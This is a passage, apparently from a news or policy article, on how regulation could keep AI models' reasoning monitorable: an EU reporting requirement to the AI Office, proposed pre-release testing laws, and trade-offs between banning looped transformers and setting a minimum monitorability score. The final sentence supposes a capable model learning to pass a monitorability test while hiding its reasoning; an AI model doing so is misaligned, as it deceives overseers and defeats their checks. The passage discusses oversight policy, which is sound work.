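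As a first step, the European Union's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request for reports on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office, the EU's regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The filing gives officials the information they would need to act, but it doesn't by itself require a lab to make its next model more readable. Tegmark hopes for laws that require companies to test models before release, starting with tests of whether chatbots encourage self-harm. He thinks concern about children could win support from both American parties and open the way to broader requirements.

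The wording of such a rule would affect the range of methods developers use. A ban on looped transformers would be easy to evade, because a lab could get the same depth by adding ordinary layers. It would also protect today's architecture from competition, even from a later looped model that was easier to monitor. A minimum monitorability score would let developers try any architecture that could reach it, but regulators would first need a test that a capable model can't learn to pass while hiding its reasoning.
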